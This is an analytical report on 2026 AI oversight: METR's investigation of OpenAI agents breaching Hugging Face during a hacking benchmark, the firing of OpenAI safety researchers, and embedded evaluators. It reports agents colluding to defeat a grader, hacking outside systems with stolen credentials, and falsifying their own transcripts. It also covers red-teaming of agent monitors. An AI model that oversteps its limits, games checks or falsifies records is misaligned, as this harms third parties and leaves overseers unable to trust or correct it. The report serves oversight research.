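The task force also recommends that the field agree on common terms and tiers of access, adopt shared standards for secure access, and update the framework as threats change. Common tiers could save evaluators from negotiating new security terms with every developer. The severity ratings are only indicative, and the task force says its lists of risks and controls are not exhaustive. The report came out in May 2026, before the summer's disclosures, and none of its seven categories specifically covers a model attacking outsiders during a test.

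METR is an obvious target for attackers because it held confidential information from four leading developers at once in the spring. In February 2026 it published its general approach to protecting the access and information that companies give it. On 31 August it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole an API key, the credential that lets a program use a model, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems.

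METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key worked only for public models, which limited the damage. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous. Anthropic's new rules reduce a related risk by requiring evaluators to keep such keys outside the environment where the model runs.

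## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face also began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were running with reduced safeguards. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

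Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

### From a shared message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI had warning signs before the attack. On 26 June, agents gained full control of an internal system that supplied them with software packages, and they were already using it to leave each other messages. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the system on 6 July, and approved a restart on 7 July. OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents.

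Within a day, some of the new agents had found a way to communicate again. One agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a message board to ask for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The benchmark's creators had not planned to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated, so they spent days trying to defeat that check instead of simply submitting the flags. OpenAI had not implemented the check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

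This search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet on 10 July, and hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

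### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, who had led METR's spring exercise, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

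On the first visit, METR received about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI and 150,000 entries from the message board. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

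On the second visit, the investigators checked how much of the attack the transcripts covered. They took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the gap does not show that it was hiding anything, but an outsider who relied on that selection would have missed most of the attack.

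For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every transcript that mentioned the board and handed over 1,196 of them, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them, and six more to an agent in the set. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

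They learned on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the work had ended after two days, the public report would have omitted one of its most important findings.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and METR praised the company's staff for their openness.

### AI agents reading the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search and classify the material and pick out passages for them to check. OpenAI provided the model for free and raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in credits, as much as the cost of some entire audits at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues describe.

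METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several of the searches the investigators had no time to read much of it.

It also made mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another time, it reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Its first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts altogether.

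Some errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of the model reviewed the summary and suggested that it might be too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

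Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis was especially awkward because the model had taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in the analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, asked whether the investigators could have used other companies' models instead. That would have reduced the risk of a model protecting copies of itself, although another company's model could share some of the same biases.

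METR thinks that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI. The errors matter less for the number of agents on the board, because a plain text search supports it. The estimate of how many joined the attack and the account of why they did so depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

### What the agents did and why

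About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in. These agents had already spent hours among others that were trying to cheat, so this rate is weak evidence of what the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board would have done.

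The agents divided the work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of those assignments on. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The group never found a general way past the scorer during the period under investigation.

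Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but nearly always continued. They usually reasoned that their task was impossible, that the research would help, and that their peers were taking part. One exception was an agent that vetoed a plan to email the owner of some data because it considered this social engineering. The same agent had earlier found the stolen credentials and helped start the attack.

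No agent tried to alert a person, and the search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false records that agents had deliberately created. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. This is mildly reassuring about their motives, but a falsified record can mislead a human investigator too. METR also cannot rule out that it missed subtler cases. In October, METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

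### What the investigators could not establish

A large share of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. METR does not know why but suspects that something external ended their runs, so nobody knows how far the attack would have gone.

The investigators also could not be sure that the message board was intact. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, because it saw several attempts to edit or delete them but no successful ones. But it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

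The most serious gap is that METR could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read what the model had written but could not put it back in the same situation and change one detail. Reruns of this kind changed Anthropic's account of what Mythos 5 had done, but METR's explanation of the agents' motives has not been tested in a comparable way. Restricting a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but OpenAI could have considered supervised experiments in an isolated environment.

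One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents might have cooperated because the company had trained agents to work with other agents in certain cases. The investigators could not pursue this because their agreement excluded it.

### OpenAI's report and METR's

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and METR's at 91. METR's report studies one week closely, while OpenAI's also covers the months before it, the company's security and its plans.

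The reports agree that the internal research model carried out most of the attack, but they are harder to compare because they use different names for it. METR calls it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", while OpenAI calls it IM1, according to *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026).

This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would provide. OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report, and METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the intrusion. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

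Much of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from OpenAI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and that its agents had also reached other third parties' systems. OpenAI had little reason to invent such damaging admissions.

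OpenAI also states that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not test this claim, which favours the company, but it thought the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI (2026) lists the security company CrowdStrike among the outside advisers that helped check what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks.

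METR's main contribution was to explain how the agents organised themselves and what goals they pursued. OpenAI had first described the message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the outside report added new details about how agents used the board.

METR also found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This corrected a July report in Fortune (2026) that they were looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's data. Taking out the impossible tasks might have removed the agents' motive, but locking away the answers would not have.

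Readers would also have learned little from a company report about how incomplete the evidence was at first, or how much of the analysis depended on an AI model.

### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

METR had published its ideas for outside investigations on 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. They covered the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would run or at least review these investigations. Investigators would try to identify the motives behind an agent's misbehaviour and trace them to its training and the conditions in which the company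 used it.

The agreement with OpenAI covered only part of this:

| Question in METR's proposal | Covered at OpenAI? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and how did the company use them? | Yes | Two models identified; OpenAI redacted some context about the main one |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Yes | To use only the specified weakness |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Yes | Detailed timeline for 7 to 13 July, with little on June |
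| How did they reason? | Yes | Account based on written reasoning, without reruns |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes | False records found, mostly aimed at the scorer |
| Did they work together? | Yes | Extensive collaboration |
| Was this part of a broader pattern? | No | – |
| Would they have done worse things in other circumstances? | No | – |
| How did training produce the behaviour, and what would correct it? | No | – |

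OpenAI asked for one additional question, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer partly suits the company, because it puts some of the blame on a benchmark that others wrote. But the evidence for it is good, because many tasks were impossible and agents consistently mentioned this.

The three questions left out matter most for predicting the next incident. Answering them would require records from other periods, experiments with the model, and information about its training. METR had one transcript from June and none of the rest. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies.

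METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR wrote that, apart from the places it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

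Some readers on LessWrong thought these terms disqualified the work. One commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. The commenter wanted neutral investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, and suggested requiring this by law if companies would not agree. Another objected that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice extended the visit when the data proved inadequate.

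The objection about scope is hard to answer, because OpenAI set the dates and the agreed questions left out three topics from METR's proposal. The objection about editing is weaker, because OpenAI let METR publish how little of the attack its first transcripts had covered, which a company determined to control the story would not have wanted. But the extra visits and data depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and a less cooperative company could have ended the investigation after two days.

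### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR's inquiry into the four incidents involving Anthropic's agents has broader terms. METR can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, so it may be able to determine whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, which it could not investigate at OpenAI.

METR and Anthropic agreed on the inquiry in September, so the initial eight-week period would have ended by late November unless they extended it. METR had not listed any findings among its updates by then, but that list is incomplete and omits the August report on OpenAI.

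## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's investigators depended on OpenAI's staff to find transcripts and answer questions. Their technical contact at the company was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. About five weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The three deny sharing company secrets and think the reasons OpenAI gave were a pretext.

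Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025. There she helped run the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. All three researchers knew many people at outside safety organisations, and the dispute is partly about what the researchers were free to tell those people.

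### The leak inquiry

OpenAI was trying to keep secret the internal design, or architecture, of its models. Some new designs might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which could make it more capable but also harder to monitor through its chain of thought. In July 2025 about forty researchers from several companies and institutes, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a paper calling this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity (The Next Web, 2026). Korbak and Balesni led the paper, and Wang was a co-author.

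Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 for companies to avoid these more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy that left out the company's secrets.

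On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting confused, though he too said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

Security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had exchanged auto-deleting messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

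The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three people but did not name them. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, along with posts about what the company had told them:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing from OpenAI | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
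| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had approval and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

### The researchers' case

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that the three did nothing outside the mandates of their jobs. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing its policies while the work went on. Korbak had to win the trust of outsiders examining one of the company's worst failures, which he could hardly do without talking to them often. He used both OpenAI's own chat system and Signal. He considers disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do have an innocent use, since someone who steals a phone cannot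 read deleted messages.

The three also had a reason not to leak the Astra story. They wanted rival companies to agree to limit designs that hide a model's reasoning, and they say the article undermined that effort. Greenblatt denies being the source and says he never shares confidential information with reporters. METR has since hired him.

OpenAI's handling of the dismissals is the strongest part of the researchers' case. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said to METR or when. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the stated reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. Wang's trouble with an inbox, for example, has no obvious connection to Korbak's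 conversations with METR.

Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests. Korbak had warned inside OpenAI for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and had complained that METR would not get enough access. Wang had coined "pacing" as a term for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

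This shows that OpenAI might have wanted the researchers gone, but not that it fired them for that reason. They had been outspoken for months before the leak inquiry and lost their jobs only after it.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company's research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

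If those claims are true, the company had good reason to act. A competitor that learned how Astra works could avoid a great deal of research. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work, and deleted messages leave no record for checking whether someone had broken its rules. An employee handling confidential evidence about a major security breach might reasonably expect to keep such a record. The company said Signal use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

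Wang's explanation of how she got access to the executive's inbox may also fail to address OpenAI's complaint. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI could still have objected to something Wang did with what she read, which she denies sharing with anyone.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI does not punish all dissent. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for pacing, so signing it cannot by itself explain why the company dismissed these three. OpenAI's research leaders also endorsed the letter's recommendations, which were to bring outside safety auditors into the company, keep models monitorable, and let staff talk openly with outside researchers.

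The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have expressed strong support for these ideas whether or not it believed in them. He thinks the company would have to back its words with signals that require sacrifice or are otherwise credible, and that clear rules on working with outsiders would be an early test.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in November the company signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the arrangement weaker than the access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

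### What neither side has made public

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rule they broke or what harm followed. It has not published the policies it calls clear. Nobody has publicly identified the source of The Information's story. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours inside the company about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised the memo with them, but they do not describe it.

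OpenAI's account of METR's role is also hard to follow. The Journal's first report, based on unnamed sources, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune without linking it to communication with METR. Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he was given for his dismissal. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI did not tell Korbak its main complaint, but then he had no chance to answer it. METR declined to comment.

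OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish its findings, but it does not explain why the company would withhold them from the people it investigated. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. The company may have feared that a written answer would become evidence in a lawsuit.

The public evidence therefore supports criticism of OpenAI's procedure better than it supports either side's account of the motive. Even if the company was right to fire all three, its remaining staff cannot learn from the case which conversations are forbidden. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but unexplained dismissals would predictably cause such fear. It could also damage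 the next outside investigation, because employees might volunteer less information.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of apparent whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but such a letter does not legally compel a reply. As of late November, there appeared to be no public answer from OpenAI and no public lawsuit or formal complaint by the three researchers.

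Citing The New York Times, the members also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The members complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it wrote to Casar on 31 August in reply to an earlier letter.

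### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and Izmailov had also spent time on it. The first reports did not make clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

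Aschenbrenner later said that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI had fired him for taking concerns about its security to the board. Mowshowitz finds this claim credible. Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI told him which action he was fired for, so he could describe the accusation in public and argue that it was unreasonable. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse. He suspects that the experience led OpenAI to say less in the later case, but he has no direct evidence of it.

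The two cases are similar enough to make outsiders suspicious, but the similarity cannot show what happened in 2026, because a company that once fired someone on a pretext may still have a valid reason to fire someone else. The earlier dismissals also came during a wider loss of safety staff. As of May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left the company. Most resigned, and some said publicly that they had lost confidence in its leaders.

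### Four kinds of sensitive information

OpenAI's phrase "sensitive information" covers material that needs very different treatment. For example, an outside reviewer might write a memo after a month at an AI company. The memo describes a new model design that hides some of the model's reasoning, and it includes a prompt that makes the model explain how to produce a nerve agent. It also reports that the company's monitor missed 30 of 100 staged attempts at sabotage, and it names an engineer who ignored an alarm in May.

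The design is a trade secret, and the company should decide whether to publish it. But a reviewer may need to know it to judge whether monitoring works, as METR did for its spring report. Under its October agreement with METR, Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR's staff, but excludes categories such as model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Without seeing the architecture, a reviewer has to rely on behavioural tests or on the company's attestation. Reviewers who do see it should be free to publish its effect on safety while leaving out how it works.

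Publishing the prompt would help a poisoner more than it would inform the public, but the people who can fix the problem should receive it immediately. Neither the company nor the reviewer should decide alone whether to release it more widely, because the company may call embarrassing material dangerous and the reviewer may underestimate a real danger. A government body such as UK AISI, which has specialists and does not sell models, would be better placed to settle a disagreement.

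The reviewer should be able to publish the monitor's failure rate even though it is unfavourable to the company. The company should have a chance to correct mistakes and add a reply. An unfavourable finding can damage a company as much as the loss of a trade secret, so the company should not decide alone whether information is a trade secret or just unfavourable. Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI partly follows this principle. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

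The engineer's name is personal data. Readers can usually understand the failure without it, so the reviewer should leave it out unless the engineer agrees or a court or regulator needs it. The same principle applies to the phones that OpenAI asked its researchers to unlock, because a personal phone also holds messages from friends and family unconnected to the company. An employer investigating a leak could ask an independent person to search the phone for relevant conversations and show the company only those.

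Much information belongs to more than one of these categories. For example, if a model writes down less of its reasoning, that is an unfavourable finding, but the cause may be a trade secret, and an employee who warns about the finding can easily reveal something about the cause. Balesni says he dealt with this by removing company secrets from his proposal and checking with his managers. If so, he took sensible precautions, but he still relied on his own judgement and on informal approval, and the company could later disagree with both.

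Under a written procedure, an employee who wanted to send a document to a reviewer could submit it to a named person, who would have two days to approve it or mark passages for removal. A record of the decision would protect an employee who followed it and give the company clear evidence against one who did not. The procedure would need an appeal to someone outside the team whose work the document criticised, because otherwise that team could block unfavourable findings by calling them trade secrets. The procedure would be too slow for some live investigations, where people may need to talk every hour. For those, the company could give staff a list of subjects to avoid and an approved channel that keeps messages.

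### What whistleblower protection covers

Ordinary whistleblower laws in the United States protect people who report violations of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws do little for AI workers who fear something dangerous but legal. An employee who reveals that a company sent false test results to a regulator may be protected, while one who warns that a lawful new design will make agents impossible to monitor may not be. Korbak's warnings were largely about lawful conduct.

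Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's AI safety law narrowed the group of people who qualify for its whistleblower protections.

A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, days before news of the dismissals broke. It was still pending in early November. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect reports of violations of federal law, of security weaknesses that could allow the theft of AI technology, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. People would need only a reasonable belief that they had seen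 such a problem. A warning that a company was deploying agents it could no longer monitor might therefore qualify even if the company had broken no existing law.

The bill would cover current and former employees of AI companies and their independent contractors. This may leave out many outside reviewers, such as Greenblatt, whose contract was with METR. The bill is also mainly meant to protect people who take concerns to the government, so it may not help an employee who shares the same concern with a private evaluator.

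Legal protection also depends on proving why a company fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it had fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is true. The bill would not have settled the October dispute either, because OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on information, and they say this was a pretext. Requiring employers to give written reasons at the time of dismissal would at least stop them from changing their explanation later.

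Company agreements can restrict employees more than the law does. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company had illegally imposed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024).

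More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a different rule in a June 2024 open letter. They asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The rule would protect some disclosures that break a confidentiality agreement, but it leaves unclear who decides that the other processes have failed. Casar and his colleagues want Altman to make a broader promise that OpenAI will not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Taken literally, that promise could cover an employee who gave a competitor a full description of Astra's design and called it a safety warning.

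Korbak, Balesni and Wang made a more modest request that avoids this problem. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In its reply, OpenAI promised to forgive good-faith mistakes and said that it does not fire people for raising concerns, but it did not include rules on working with outside organisations.

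## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks before news of the dismissals broke, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside reviewers into their offices. These embedded assessors, or embedded evaluators, work on a developer's premises with access to some of its internal systems but are not its employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made them the first step in a plan to slow how fast AI models improve, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the promised access as comparable to an employee's, so that evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access", Boise State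 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports.

Much of the later argument is about that phrase. A new employee on a safety team can usually search the company's documents, read what colleagues write to each other, and ask them questions in person. An assessor who has only a model and a list of approved files can check what is on the list, but is unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to put there.

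The companies also had to agree on what the assessors could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. An assessor may need information that a company regards as valuable property in order to judge a risk, and this has led to disputes over redactions. By mid-October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic had become more open in its negotiations.

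### What assessors should examine

On 22 September, OpenAI published its own priorities for safety assessors in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. The document covers four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific statement about a model's safety that can be tested against evidence. An example would be "Training did not reward this model for deceiving users." Each claim should specify the dangers and circumstances it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims and must also state the remaining risk and uncertainty.

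OpenAI wants several assessors to examine its safety cases, each taking the parts that suit their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception, evasion of restrictions or reward hacking (getting credit for a task without properly doing it). OpenAI also wants assessors with grey-box access, a partial view of a model's workings, to test whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Assessors would also test how agents interact with access controls and similar defences under realistic conditions.

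Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. The delay makes sense for a weakness an attacker could use. It is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a safety case rests on poor evidence, because nobody can exploit that finding and the company may still be relying on the safety case.

A company that writes its own safety cases also chooses which claims to make. On 14 October, METR published a proposal that starts from the dangers rather than from a company's claims. METR wants developers to help it produce public evidence on misalignment, undetected harm by internal agents, and the acceleration of AI research.

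The work on misalignment would include asking whether training hides evidence of a worse problem. Suppose a monitor catches an agent lying to its user, and the company trains the model until the monitor finds no more lies. The model may have become honest or learned to lie in ways the monitor misses. An assessor who sees only the finished model would struggle to tell which. With earlier checkpoints and the training records, the assessor could find the point at which the lies disappeared and look at what the model did instead.

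METR therefore says that people running independent experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee studying similar questions would have, as quoted in Mother Jones. It also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters.

### Two earlier trials

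METR had already tried working inside both companies. METR's *Updates* dates its report on Anthropic to 26 March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published, and METR thought none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

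Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version. The exercise also gave Anthropic records of agents carrying out covert attacks and a small test of how well a model can think of attack strategies, both of which could help it improve its monitors. METR drew on the findings for the risk report on four companies that it published in May.

The trial at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. Reuters reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on its premises and gave them devices that never left the site.

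The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the exercise ended.

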